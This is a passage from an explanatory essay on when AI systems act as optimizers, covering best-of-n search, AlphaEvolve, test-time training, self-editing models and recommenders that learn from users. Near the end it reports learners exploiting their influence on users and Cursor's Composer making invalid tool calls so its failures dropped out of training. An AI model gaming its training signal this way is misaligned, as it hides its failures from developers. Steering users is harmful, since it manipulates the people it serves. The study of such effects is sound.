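| 20 | 88% |
| 50 | 99.5% |

The model is the same in every row, but with 20 attempts and a checker, the system as a whole is an optimizer because it generates alternatives and keeps the best. Its objective is explicit in the checker's code, so the model does not need to represent it.

The calculation assumes the attempts are independent. If the model always solved a tenth of the problems and always failed the rest, 20 attempts would still solve only 10%. The checker matters as much. Suppose the checker accepts 5% of wrong answers, and the program returns the first accepted answer. With 20 attempts, the program returns something 96% of the time, but a correct answer only 66% of the time. More attempts can't raise this above 69%, because the program searches for answers that pass the check, whether or not they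 are right.

When no checker exists, a program can collect many answers from the model and choose the most common one. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, reports results for its model R1-Zero on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for high school students. Single attempts were right 77.9% of the time, and the most common answer among 64 attempts was right 86.7%. Voting scores an answer by how many attempts agree on it, so it doesn't help when the model usually makes the same mistake.

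Code can also search through partial solutions. In tree search with a language model, the model proposes and rates next steps, while an ordinary search algorithm chooses which branch to continue.

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve searches through computer programs. As *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes it, a person supplies instructions, a starting program and an evaluator that scores programs. AlphaEvolve then repeats three steps:

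1. It takes programs from a database and asks a language model to modify them.
2. It compiles the new programs, and the evaluator scores them.
3. It adds only correct, high-ranking programs to the database, while preserving some variety.

The language model supplies the variation and the evaluator does the selecting. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) notes that all of this happens at inference time, without training the model on the target problem. (Other methods also update the weights on the problem at hand.)

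*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) mostly uses AlphaEvolve to evolve programs that are themselves search algorithms. Running the language model takes a lot of compute, but the programs it writes can search at scale with much less. One optimizer therefore selects others, which is the structure that Hubinger and colleagues warned about in trained networks, except that these inner optimizers are code that people can read.

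### Search taught from examples

Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Stream of Search (SoS)*, trained a model to do the searching itself. They ran 12 simple search strategies on Countdown problems with four numbers and wrote out each step, including dead ends. This produced 500,000 training texts, only 57% of which reached the target number. They trained a second model with the same design on the same problems, but gave it only a correct, direct solution to each.

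The model trained on whole searches solved 51.3% of new problems, compared with 25.7% for the model trained only on direct solutions, even though the search model's training texts contained far fewer correct solutions.

This model writes out both the alternatives and its comparison of each final result with the target. The objective is unusually explicit for a trained model because the target number appears in every state it writes. Other parts of the search, such as its estimates of which branches are promising, remain hidden in the weights.

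Gandhi and colleagues trained the model further, in one version by repeatedly training it on its own successful searches. The improved models solved about 4% of a set of difficult problems that none of the 12 strategies in the original examples could solve.

Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond A\**, trained a transformer to imitate A\*, a standard algorithm for finding shortest paths. A\* keeps a list of places it could explore next and always picks the one with the lowest sum of the path length so far and the estimated length remaining. Once the transformer could write out such searches for Sokoban puzzles, the researchers had it attempt each training puzzle 32 times. They kept the shortest attempt that contained an optimal solution, provided it was shorter than the original example, and trained the model on the results.

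After three rounds, the model, called Searchformer, solved 93.7% of new puzzles optimally. Training had also made its search more efficient, and on the puzzles it solved optimally, its written searches were on average 26.8% shorter than those of A\*.

Writing out the search was less necessary here than in Countdown. A model of the same size trained only on solutions found optimal solutions to 86.8% of the puzzles, and one about 17 times larger did so for 92.2%.

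### Search strengthened by reinforcement learning

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without showing it examples of how to reason. For each question, the model produced 16 responses, and simple rules checked the final answer and the format. The training procedure compared each response's reward with the group:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

Suppose 4 of the 16 responses are correct, and the reward is 1 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one. The correct responses then get an advantage of 1.73 and the incorrect ones −0.58. Training makes the tokens in the correct responses more likely, including any dead ends the model wrote before recovering. Backtracking can therefore become more common even though no rule rewards it directly.

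During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its responses became much longer. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common. In one published example, the model starts to solve an equation, stops partway and goes through the derivation again.

Reinforcement learning may have selected and strengthened a habit the model already had, though DeepSeek presents the reasoning as emerging from that training. The model's original training data included many web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models, and DeepSeek acknowledges that the data contained a significant volume of reasoning. The use of "wait" also rose most sharply after step 8,000, and DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length at step 8,200, which may explain part of the increase.

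During training, sampling 16 responses is a search with an explicit objective, much like best-of-n. That search ends with training, so when someone later asks R1-Zero a new question, no rule compares its answer with a known solution. The model generates alternatives within one response, and any scoring has to come from its own written checks or its activations. The prompt states the problem, but the standard the model uses to abandon one approach and try another is somewhere in its weights.

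### A proof on the third day

Long runs combine search in the model's text with search in the surrounding code. *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) reports that the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) proved the conjecture with a research system running instances of a non-public Anthropic model. The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture implies that, on most random inputs, a quantum computer cannot answer a yes-or-no question with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer needs. The system had a complete proof during the third day and later improved the result twice.

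The proof assistant Lean, which checks every step by computer, accepted the final version. Lean is close to the perfect checker in the best-of-n calculation, but it can only check the statement it is given. The formal version therefore covers the original conjecture as well as the main theorem, as Swayne (2026) reports in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups*.

A search that lasts days depends on far more than one forward pass. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) writes that he does not know what role PSI's *harness*, the software around the model, played compared with the model itself. The harness might have compared many attempts and combined the best, or it might mainly have kept the model running while the model chose what to try next. The proof would be equally correct either way, but we would learn much more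 about the model in the second case.

### Is the written search doing the work?

A model could write text that looks like a search but find its answer in some other way. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) tested this with 30-by-30 mazes, because a program can check every step of a written A\* search. They trained one model on solutions alone, a second on solutions that each followed the correct search, and a third on mazes and their solutions, each paired with the search from an unrelated maze.

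| Training examples | Mazes solved | Correct answers with a fully valid search |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions only | 10.0% | – |
| Correct searches | 79.9% | 97.7% |
| Searches from other mazes | 83.3% | 0% |

The third model did slightly better than the second, although the searches it wrote did not fit the mazes it was solving. The advantage of irrelevant searches was larger when the models trained on a more cave-like kind of maze. On a related kind of maze that neither model had trained on, the model with irrelevant searches solved 95.4% and the model with correct searches solved 62.1%.

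Reinforcement learning could also improve a model's answers without improving its searches. It raised the cave model's accuracy on its own kind of maze from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of its correct answers with a valid search fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. That share stayed high in the model from the table that had learned from correct searches.

These results show that writing out a search can improve a model's answers even when the written search doesn't produce them. The extra text also gives the model more forward passes, and some of the useful computation may happen in its activations. But the second model may still have used its valid searches, because two models can reach similar accuracy by different methods, as the two tic-tac-toe programs did.

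A more direct test would be to edit a search while the model is writing it. If researchers marked the correct branch as a dead end and the model then chose another path, the written search would be guiding the answer. If the model still gave the original path, the written search would have little effect on the answer.

The objection is weaker for Countdown. Gandhi and colleagues counted a problem as solved only if the written search contained a correct path to the target, so the text had to be relevant to the problem. The objection doesn't apply to best-of-n or AlphaEvolve, where ordinary code compares the attempts, because keeping the best attempt would still be a search even if every attempt were a blind guess.

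General reasoning models such as R1 are the hardest to judge. *Position* (2025) argues against calling the text these models write "thinking", and notes that researchers cannot formally check it as they can a written A\* search. In *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning*, a survey of more than 300 papers, Anand, Ramesh and colleagues (2026) doubt that written reasoning faithfully reflects the computation behind it.

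Reasoning length is not a reliable sign either. DeepSeek reports that R1 uses more tokens on harder problems, which would fit a search that continues until it succeeds. Valmeekam's first maze model also produced more text on harder mazes of the kind it was trained on, and the length of its text had a rank correlation of 0.98 with the length of A\*'s. The correlation was 0.02 on an unfamiliar kind of maze.

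### Where the system's boundary should be drawn

Whether something is an optimizing system depends on how much of it one includes. The most useful boundary is the smallest one that contains whatever generates the alternatives, whatever scores them and whatever keeps the better ones:

| Arrangement | What generates alternatives | What scores them | Is the objective explicit? | Smallest system that searches |
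|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | Repeated runs of the model | A checker or a vote | Yes, in code | Model, sampling program and scorer |
| AlphaEvolve | The model's changes to programs | The evaluator | Yes, in code | Model, database and evaluator |
| Stream of Search | The model's text | Written comparisons with the target, and hidden estimates | Mostly, in the text | Model and its text |
| R1-Zero in use | The model's text | Written checks and hidden estimates | Only partly | Model and its text, if the text guides the answer |

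In the last two rows, the boundary should include the text, because a single pass may only add two numbers. If training produces a model that searches this way, "mesa-optimizer" is a reasonable name for the model running in its loop. The name does not fit best-of-n or AlphaEvolve as a whole, because programmers wrote the outer search and its objective.

Even if we treat the whole system as the optimizer, most of its optimization comes from training, which produced a model whose attempts succeed one time in ten. The outer search, which chooses the best of 20 attempts, adds at most log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits, of optimization. In Millidge's terms, the system adds a little direct optimization to a large amount of amortized optimization.

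The boundary still matters for predicting what a system will do. Replacing AlphaEvolve's evaluator would direct its proposals towards a different goal without changing the model's weights. A developer who tests one answer at a time might measure a 10% success rate on a dangerous task, while a user with a good checker and 20 attempts would succeed 88% of the time. Tests of a model therefore need to include the loops, tools and checkers that people are likely to build around it.

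## What changes when a model updates its weights while it runs?

AlphaEvolve can try thousands of programs without changing the language model that writes them. *Test-time training*, by contrast, updates some of a model's weights by gradient descent while people are using the model. As in ordinary training, each step subtracts the step size times the slope of the loss from those weights.

Suppose a model has a single weight w that starts at 0, and it receives the input 1 with the target 2. With the loss ½(2 − w)² and a step size of 0.5, the slope at 0 is −2, so the first step moves the weight to 1.0. The slope there is −1, so the second step moves the weight to 1.5. The model's output for this input therefore rises from 0 to 1.5.

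Nobody supplies the right answer during use, so the model needs another training target. *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2019) derives the target from the input itself, a technique called *self-supervision*. The paper's image classifier learned to name the object in a picture and to tell whether a program had rotated the picture by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, using the same early layers for both tasks. The program records each rotation, so the second task needs no human labels. For each new picture, the system took ten gradient steps on the rotation loss, named the object and discarded the weight changes. An online version took one step per picture and kept the updated weights for the next one.

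The same network with fixed weights correctly classified 42.4% of video frames from seven classes. Test-time training raised this to 45.2%, and the online version reached 45.4%. Accuracy rose from 66.7% to 77.8% on ships but did not change on airplanes. Sun and colleagues attribute the lack of change to rotation being a less meaningful task for airplanes. The running system changes its weights to minimize rotation error, which helps only if those changes also make it better at naming objects.

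Later methods optimize other things, and their changes last for different lengths of time:

| Form | What the updates try to improve | How long the change lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Layers that train as they read | Prediction of one part of the input from another | One text |
| Fine-tuning on a task | Answers to the task's examples | One task |
| Reinforcement learning on a problem | Reward for attempted solutions | One problem, often over hours or days |

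### Layers that train as they read

An attention layer stores a key and a value for every earlier token, so each new token costs more as the text gets longer. Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)*, replaced this growing list with a small model f, whose weights W summarize the text so far. For each token, the layer takes a gradient step on the squared error

‖f(key; W) − value‖²

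and then outputs f(query; W). In the one-weight example, 1 would be the key and 2 the value.

Training happens in two nested loops. Before use, the *outer loop* trains the rest of the network to predict the next token, including how it computes the keys, values and queries. The *inner loop* changes only W and starts again with each text. The outer loop therefore determines what the inner loop learns from a text.

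Sun and colleagues tested networks with up to 1.3 billion weights. The networks' predictions kept improving through texts of 32,000 tokens, while those of Mamba, another design with a fixed-size memory, stopped improving after 16,000. The main difficulty was speed, because each step starts from the result of the previous one and modern chips handle such sequential work poorly. The researchers therefore calculated the gradients for 16 tokens at a time and accepted slightly worse predictions.

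*Titans* (2025) combines attention over recent text with a memory network that learns during use, and reports handling inputs of more than 2 million tokens. *Titans Revisited* (2025) notes that the original came without code and left several design choices unclear, which made its results hard to reproduce.

*Select-TTT* (2026) describes another barrier to using specialized layers, which can require compute-intensive training from scratch. Some newer methods add a memory to a conventional network instead. *MoNe* (2026) keeps the main network frozen, updates separate memory weights while reading a document, and then answers questions without further updates. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) puts a small set of changeable weights inside existing layers and trains the network further to use them.

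Whether such a layer optimizes anything depends partly on its loss. With a squared error, the steps shrink as the error shrinks, so the weight in the example approaches 2 and settles there. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* instead uses the loss −(w · key) · value, which has no minimum. Its slope is the same at every weight, so repeated steps would take the weight to 1, 2, 3 and so on, without stopping at the target. The method takes only one step for each pair, which adds the product of key and value to the memory. The resulting sum is the same one that a linear attention layer computes.

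Liu, Elflein and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention*, found that such layers can work even if the inner loop fails at its task. They reversed the sign of the inner update, so that every step worsened the match between keys and values, and retrained the networks from scratch. A language model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, improved from 16.43 to 16.19, and an image classifier's accuracy rose from 79.34% to 79.61%. The reversal does little harm because the rest of the network can learn to flip the sign back. In networks trained the normal way, extra inner steps at run time lowered the inner loss but made the final predictions worse.

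Liu and colleagues also prove that a broad class of these layers can be rewritten as linear attention. The proof alone does not rule out optimization, because with a squared error the "values" in the rewritten formula contain the remaining error. The reversed-sign experiment is stronger evidence against it. Designers did build an optimizer of prediction error into these layers, but lowering that error cannot be what makes them useful if they work just as well when it rises. The result does not cover methods whose inner steps use the network's final loss, such as its error in predicting the next token.

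### Fine-tuning on one task's examples

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) consists of puzzles that show a few pairs of input and output grids and ask for the output that goes with a new input. A model can read the pairs in its prompt, or it can train on them first. Ekin Akyürek and colleagues developed a method for training on the pairs, and *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes and builds on it. A program rotates, flips and resizes the example grids to make more training data, then fine-tunes a small set of added weights on that data. The model then produces an output for the new input.

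Zweiger and colleagues tested this on eight ARC puzzles with a language model of about 1 billion weights. The model solved none of them from the prompt alone and all of them after fine-tuning with well-chosen settings. The researchers had selected puzzles that fine-tuning could solve, so the perfect score is weak evidence of how the model would do on ARC as a whole. But the result shows that gradient steps can teach a small model something it fails to learn from the same examples in its prompt.

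The optimizer here is ordinary gradient descent, which minimizes the error on the examples and stops before the model answers. Training and use are still separate stages, but the system goes through both for every puzzle.

### Reinforcement learning on a single problem

In reinforcement learning at run time, the model attempts the problem, changes its weights according to the results and tries again. This requires a reward, even though nobody knows the correct answer yet. Test-Time Reinforcement Learning (TTRL) rewards answers that agree with the majority of the model's attempts. Like majority voting, this can favour a mistake that most attempts share, and training then makes the mistake more common.

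AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, has a more reliable reward because it writes proofs that Lean can check. Like AlphaZero, it guides a tree search with a network, but the moves are steps in a proof. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, describe what it does when search alone fails:

1. A language model writes hundreds of thousands of variants of the problem, including simpler cases, generalizations and possible intermediate steps.
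2. A copy of AlphaProof's network, together with the tree search, tries to prove or disprove the variants and the original.
3. Lean checks the results, and the copy trains on the successful proofs and disproofs.
4. The process repeats until it proves the original problem or uses up its computing budget.

The variants are necessary because AlphaProof learns only from successful attempts, and it would have none if it trained only on a problem it could not solve.

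The table compares results on past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and the Putnam competition for undergraduates. A TPU is one of Google's AI chips.

| Method | Average computing per problem | IMO problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search alone | 2 TPU minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search alone | 12 TPU hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Learning on variants | 50 TPU days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
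| Learning on variants | 500 TPU days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

Hubert and colleagues say that learning often finds proofs that more search would not, but these figures don't separate the effect of learning from that of extra computing. Learning used 50 TPU days, 100 times as much computing as the longest search, and added 10.2 points on the IMO problems. Lengthening the search 360-fold, from 2 minutes to 12 hours, had already added 10.5 points. A search lasting 50 TPU days might have closed some of the gap.

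At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, after two to three days of this training on each. One of the three was a problem that only five human contestants solved.

*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) made a fairer comparison. Its method, TTT-Discover, trained gpt-oss-120b on one problem at a time for 50 steps. At each step, the model wrote 512 attempts, a program scored them, and the scores determined the next weight update. Later attempts could start from earlier solutions. A run cost about $500. The researchers also tested the same model with its weights frozen, both on its own and in OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve. Each of these tests used the same total of 25,600 attempts.

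| Problem | Best human result | Frozen model, best attempt | Frozen model with OpenEvolve | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős' minimum overlap (lower is better) | 0.380927 | 0.380906 | 0.380965 | 0.380876 |
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower is better) | 1.50973 | 1.51004 | 1.50719 | 1.50287 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher is better) | 0.9015 | 0.9344 | 0.9449 | 0.9591 |
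| TriMul program on an A100 chip (microseconds) | 4,531.5 | 9,219.7 | – | 2,198.2 |

The first two mathematical results and the TriMul program were the best known at the time. AlphaEvolve had already reached 0.9610 on the second inequality with other models. In another programming contest, TTT-Discover beat the frozen model but not the best human entry.

Updating the weights probably accounts for much of the improvement, but not necessarily all of it. The frozen model started each of its 25,600 attempts from scratch. OpenEvolve does reuse earlier solutions, but it lost many attempts because its prompts grew too long. Updating the weights also takes extra computation, which the number of attempts doesn't measure.

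TTT-Discover differs from ordinary reinforcement learning in what it rewards. A model that will serve many users should do well on average, but a search for a record needs only one excellent attempt. Yuksekgonul and colleagues therefore maximize

log(average of e^(β · reward))

where a larger β gives more weight to the best attempts. Suppose one policy always earns 1, while another earns 3 a tenth of the time and otherwise 0. The first has the higher average, 1 against 0.3. With β = 2, however, the first scores 2 and the second about 3.7, so training favours the risky policy. With 512 attempts, the risky policy would almost certainly earn a 3 at least once.

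This is a clear case of an optimizing system. While it runs, it changes both the candidate solutions and the weights that generate them, and it scores the candidates with an explicit reward. It returns the best solution from the whole run, and the updated model is only a means of finding that solution. As with AlphaEvolve, the optimizer is the whole combination of model, evaluator and surrounding code, and engineers wrote its objective.

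### Models that generate their own updates

In all these methods, people decide how the weights should change. SEAL, the system in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, lets the model make part of that decision. After reading a passage, the model writes a *self-edit*, such as a list of facts that follow from the passage. A program fine-tunes the model on the self-edit, then tests it with questions without showing it the passage again.

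The researchers used reinforcement learning to improve the self-edits. The model wrote several for each passage, the program applied each one separately, and training reinforced the one that led to the most correct answers. The table shows accuracy on questions about new passages, for a model with 7 billion weights:

| Fine-tuning data | One passage at a time | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
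| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and the model's own text, before reinforcement learning | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and text by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| Self-edits after reinforcement learning | 47.0% | 43.8% |

On the ARC puzzles, a self-edit specifies the transformations and training settings. Reinforcement learning raised the share of self-edits that led to a correct answer from 20% to 72.5%, though the result comes from only 40 attempts on the eight puzzles.

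SEAL compares self-edits during reinforcement learning, before anyone uses the model. After this training, the model writes self-edits and the program applies them without checking which works best. The gradient steps still reduce the model's error on the text it has written, but its skill at writing useful text is amortized, like that of a policy network used without search.

Lasting updates can also damage earlier abilities, a problem called *catastrophic forgetting*. When Zweiger and colleagues applied self-edits for one passage after another, accuracy on earlier passages gradually fell, though it did not collapse. *STABLE* (2025) adds a gate that tests each edit, then accepts, scales down or rejects it.

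The damage depends on the training objective as well as the number of edits. Saka (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?*, trained models to predict the words of individual facts. The models could then recall only 30% of the facts in a chat, compared with 80% when the facts were in the prompt. Their scores on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, also fell by 36 to 38 points. In a separate experiment, Saka gave models a rule in their prompt, recorded their judgements, and trained them to make the same judgements without the prompt. After training, the models did about as well without the rule in the prompt as with it, and their maths scores did not change.

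In November 2026, Fan, He and colleagues, in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, let a model with 27 billion weights edit those weights directly, without gradients. The model could inspect its weights, run itself and see graded answers. It looked for the cause of its errors, changed the weights it had linked to them, and submitted an edit only if its own tests supported it. One such edit raised its accuracy by 6.6 percentage points on 490 problems it had not seen. A model with 2 billion weights made no edits.

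Unlike SEAL in use, this model checks whether a change helps before keeping it, so it is searching over its own weights during the session. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, GPT-6 Astra edited 0.016% of the weights of a much smaller model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, and raised Qwen's score on a set of maths problems from 7.9% to 48.1%. The optimizing system, Astra with its tools, was separate from the model being optimized.

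### Is this only a faster kind of memory?

The objection that updating weights during use is just a fast form of memory is mostly right for layers that train as they process text. Sun and colleagues describe W as "merely a hidden state, not a parameter" of the larger network. *Delayed Supervision for Test-Time Language Models* (2026) likewise treats the changing weights as a memory of one sequence, while the slow weights that control the updates stay fixed. A standard transformer also stores information about the text it is processing, and it makes little difference whether engineers call the stored numbers weights or activations.

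A memory can also be part of an optimizer. The beads in Michie's matchboxes recorded past games, and changing them improved the device's play.

A model can also optimize on a text without forming a useful memory of it. Saka updated ordinary language models with one gradient step after every 128 tokens of a book, measuring their predictions before each step. One model with 1.7 billion weights improved on all 98 books. On 20 of them, its average loss without updates was 3.09, whether it saw the last 2,000 tokens or the last 32,000. With updates, and seeing only 2,000 tokens, its loss was 2.92. But when questions depended on earlier parts of a document, the updates recovered none of the accuracy that models lost by seeing only the end. The weights had adapted to the document's style and vocabulary but had not retained the facts needed to answer the questions.

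The objection is weakest for reinforcement learning on a single problem. TTT-Discover stores earlier attempts, but it also scores them and changes the model to make better attempts more likely, which storing them would not do by itself.

"Trained, then used" is a poor description of a system that updates its weights while it runs. AlphaProof runs essentially the same learning loop before it receives a problem and while it works on one. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) describes the division between training and inference as dissolving into "a continuum of update timescales". This matters for testing because a developer who evaluates gpt-oss-120b before a TTT-Discover run is testing different weights from those that generate the later attempts.

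## What is the optimizer when a deployed system keeps learning?

Some companies train their deployed models continuously. They record how people respond to a model's outputs, train on those records and release the updated weights, often within hours. Unlike test-time training, which fits a model to a text or problem it has received, this process trains the model on its users' behavior, which may depend on what the model has shown them.

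### Products that train on their users

*Monolith* (Liu, Zou et al., 2022) describes a recommendation system from ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. When someone clicks on or likes an item, a program creates a training example by joining that action to a record of the information the model had when it made its prediction. The trainer uses each example as it arrives and regularly sends changed weights to the machines that serve users. Most weights each describe a single user or item, and changes to these go out about once a minute. The weights of the shared network change more slowly, so they go out once a day.

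To measure the benefit of frequent updates, the researchers trained a model on five days of advertising data and had it predict clicks over the next two. They scored it by the chance that it ranks a clicked ad above an ignored one. Without further training, it scored about 79.4%. Updates every five hours raised this to 79.66%, and updates every half hour to 79.80%. In a live test on one of ByteDance's advertising models, the same measure improved by 14–18% on each of seven days. The live gain was much larger than the simulated one, so the benefit must depend heavily on the application.

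A *contextual bandit* is a simpler learner for the same kind of job. It receives facts about a user, picks one item and observes the reward for that item only, so it must sometimes try other items to learn their rewards. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) note in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* that researchers often discuss using bandits to recommend content, although bandit algorithms typically assume that their choices do not change the users.

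Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, uses reinforcement learning. Its Tab model suggests the programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain its reward with a simplified version: 0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepts, −0.25 for one the user rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for a suggestion is

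0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so a suggestion is worth showing only when p is above 25%. The policy gradient needs examples from the current version of the model, so Cursor has to release each new version to users before it can calculate the next update.

Cursor later applied the method to Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues write that each cycle turns billions of tokens of user interactions into rewards, adjusts all the weights, and tests the new version before release.

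| System | Signal | Time between updates | Measured change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monolith | Clicks, likes and similar actions | About a minute for user and item weights, a day for shared weights | Ranking measure up 14–18% in a live test |
| Cursor Tab | Accepted and rejected suggestions | 1.5 to 2 hours | 21% fewer suggestions, with a 28% higher acceptance rate |
| Composer | Users' responses to its work | About 5 hours at the fastest | Edits that stay in the code up 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-ups down 3.13% |

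The two figures for Tab nearly cancel out, because 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. On the same number of requests, programmers would accept about as many suggestions as before, so the improvement came from showing them fewer bad ones.

### Do chatbots learn from each conversation?

As of late 2026, no public evidence shows that any leading chatbot continuously updates its weights from conversations. In October 2026, Google Research's *The sleep framework* described language models as "largely static" once deployed. In January 2026, Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explained that telling a chatbot it did a good job has no effect on its weights. These are general statements, not checks of every product, and a company could update a model more often than it announces.

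Chatbots remember things about their users by storing text. Hornstein reports in *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI* that ChatGPT keeps details about people and that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, takes notes on their preferences. The model can later read this text like any other part of a prompt.

The weights change in batches. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year. Elon Musk promised weekly upgrades to the chatbot Grok 4.20 in March 2026, according to BASENOR's *Grok 4.20 Is Live* (2026), a vendor's blog post. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Musk's company SpaceXAI has since bought Cursor and trained Grok 4.5 alongside it, but this doesn't show that Grok learns continuously. Among products built on language models, Composer is the closest known case to continuous learning, because it can be released several times a day.

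Companies have reasons to be cautious about letting deployed models keep learning. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* lists forgetting, privacy, deliberately corrupted data and the difficulty of undoing a bad update. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* adds the testing problem that TTT-Discover also has, using the example of a coding assistant whose weights change whenever a user accepts or rejects a suggestion. Cursor avoids the extreme form of this problem by testing each version of Composer, though it has only a few hours for each one.

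### A loop that changes its user

Between updates, a recommendation model may be a fixed mapping from users to items that does not compare possible futures. At every update, the trainer varies the weights, and users score the results through their clicks. So the smallest system that optimizes for clicks consists of the model, the trainer and the log of what users did.

Suppose a user clicks item A 50% of the time and item B 48% of the time, and each showing raises an item's click rate by one percentage point. A program always shows the item with the higher current rate. For simplicity, assume the program always has the exact value of both rates.

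| Showings so far | Click rate for A | Click rate for B | Next item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 48% | A |
| 1 | 51% | 48% | A |
| 10 | 60% | 48% | A |
| 50 | 100% | 48% | A |

The program never shows B. A difference of two percentage points has grown to 52, although the program only ever picked the item more likely to get a click now. The outcome also depends on chance. If the program had shown B three times at the start, B would have been at 51%, and the user would have ended up always clicking B.

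A frozen model that always showed A would change this user in the same way, but it would not adapt to a disturbance. If the user has a bad experience and stops clicking A for good, the frozen model keeps showing A, like the two-action policy after someone swapped its payoffs. The loop switches to B and raises its click rate from 48% towards 100%. Because it adapts, the loop is a controller in Demski's sense and, with the user included, an optimizing system in Flint's.

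This loop never accepts a lower click rate now to get more clicks later. Suppose instead that each showing of B raises its rate by two points, while A still gains one. Over ten showings, A would average 5.45 clicks and B 5.70. A planner would choose B, accepting a lower click rate for the first two showings to build up the user's taste for it. The loop would still choose A. In the original example, both would choose A, so observing that a system changes its users does not show whether it chooses items in order to change them.

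### When training rewards changing the users

Krueger and colleagues call it *auto-induced distributional shift* when a system's behaviour changes the data it later receives. This can be harmless or even useful, as when a collision alarm works well and fewer collisions appear in its data. But a system meant to predict people's clicks can raise its accuracy by making people more predictable, or by driving away those who are hard to predict. The researchers tested which training methods produce learners that exploit this shift even though the designer wants them to optimize only for immediate results.

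One of their tests is a prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the immediate reward by 0.5 but lowers the reward on the next move by 1. An agent that always defects therefore gets −0.5 per move, while one that always cooperates gets 0. The designer has set the training method to count only the immediate reward, so the agent should defect. Cooperation means that training has produced an agent that gives up immediate reward for more reward later.

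A plain policy gradient method passed the test, but *population-based training* often failed it. This method trains several learners in parallel, regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. A learner that tends to cooperate is often in the better row of the table when the learners are compared, so it gets copied. Larger populations and more frequent comparisons led to more failures. Adding a second policy gradient loop on top of the first also produced cooperation, but only when the second loop added up rewards over more than one move.

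Q-learning failed even with no outer loop. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating about 80–90% of the time, even though it ignored future rewards. It usually repeated its previous move, so it mostly cooperated after cooperating and defected after defecting, which made cooperation look better than it was.

The supervised version of the test gave similar results. The learner had to predict two random numbers, for which 0 was always the best guess. Guessing above 0.5 for one of them made the other less variable on the next step, which reduced later errors. With ordinary gradient descent, the guesses stayed near 0, while population-based training with many learners often led to less accurate guesses for one number, which made the other easier to predict.

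Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site. Showing readers an article increased their interest in its topic, and readers who disliked what they saw visited less often. A small network trained by gradient descent alone changed its audience, which the researchers had designed the simulation to allow. With population-based training, the network became accurate sooner, but readers' interests and the mix of readers also changed faster, and interests changed more overall. After a few hundred steps, the audience typically consisted of a single type of reader. The extra change appeared only among networks with more than 60% accuracy, which suggests that a learner has to be fairly accurate before it can exploit the effect.

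They tried to remove the incentive by moving each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another learner benefited from its investments. This brought behaviour in the simple tests close to normal but did not work on the simulated news site.

These experiments show that the training method can determine whether a system exploits its influence on users, even when the objective stays the same. They don't show how much real recommendations change people's tastes, because the simulation assumes that they do. The assumption has some support, since experiments cited in the paper found that people who had seen a fake news story later rated it as more accurate. Ordinary product development could carry a similar risk. A company that compares versions of a model over several weeks and keeps the one with the most clicks is running its own outer loop, which could favour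 a version that changes its users even if each version is short-sighted.

### Composer's missing failures

A deployed system can also change its training data without changing anyone's tastes. Cursor's model Composer often has to call tools, for example to read a file. Cursor originally discarded any training example that contained an invalid call. Composer then learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which kept those failures out of its training data. Ordinary reinforcement is enough to explain this. Training made failed attempts less likely and never penalized invalid calls, so invalid calls became more likely. Cursor fixed the problem by counting invalid calls as failures.

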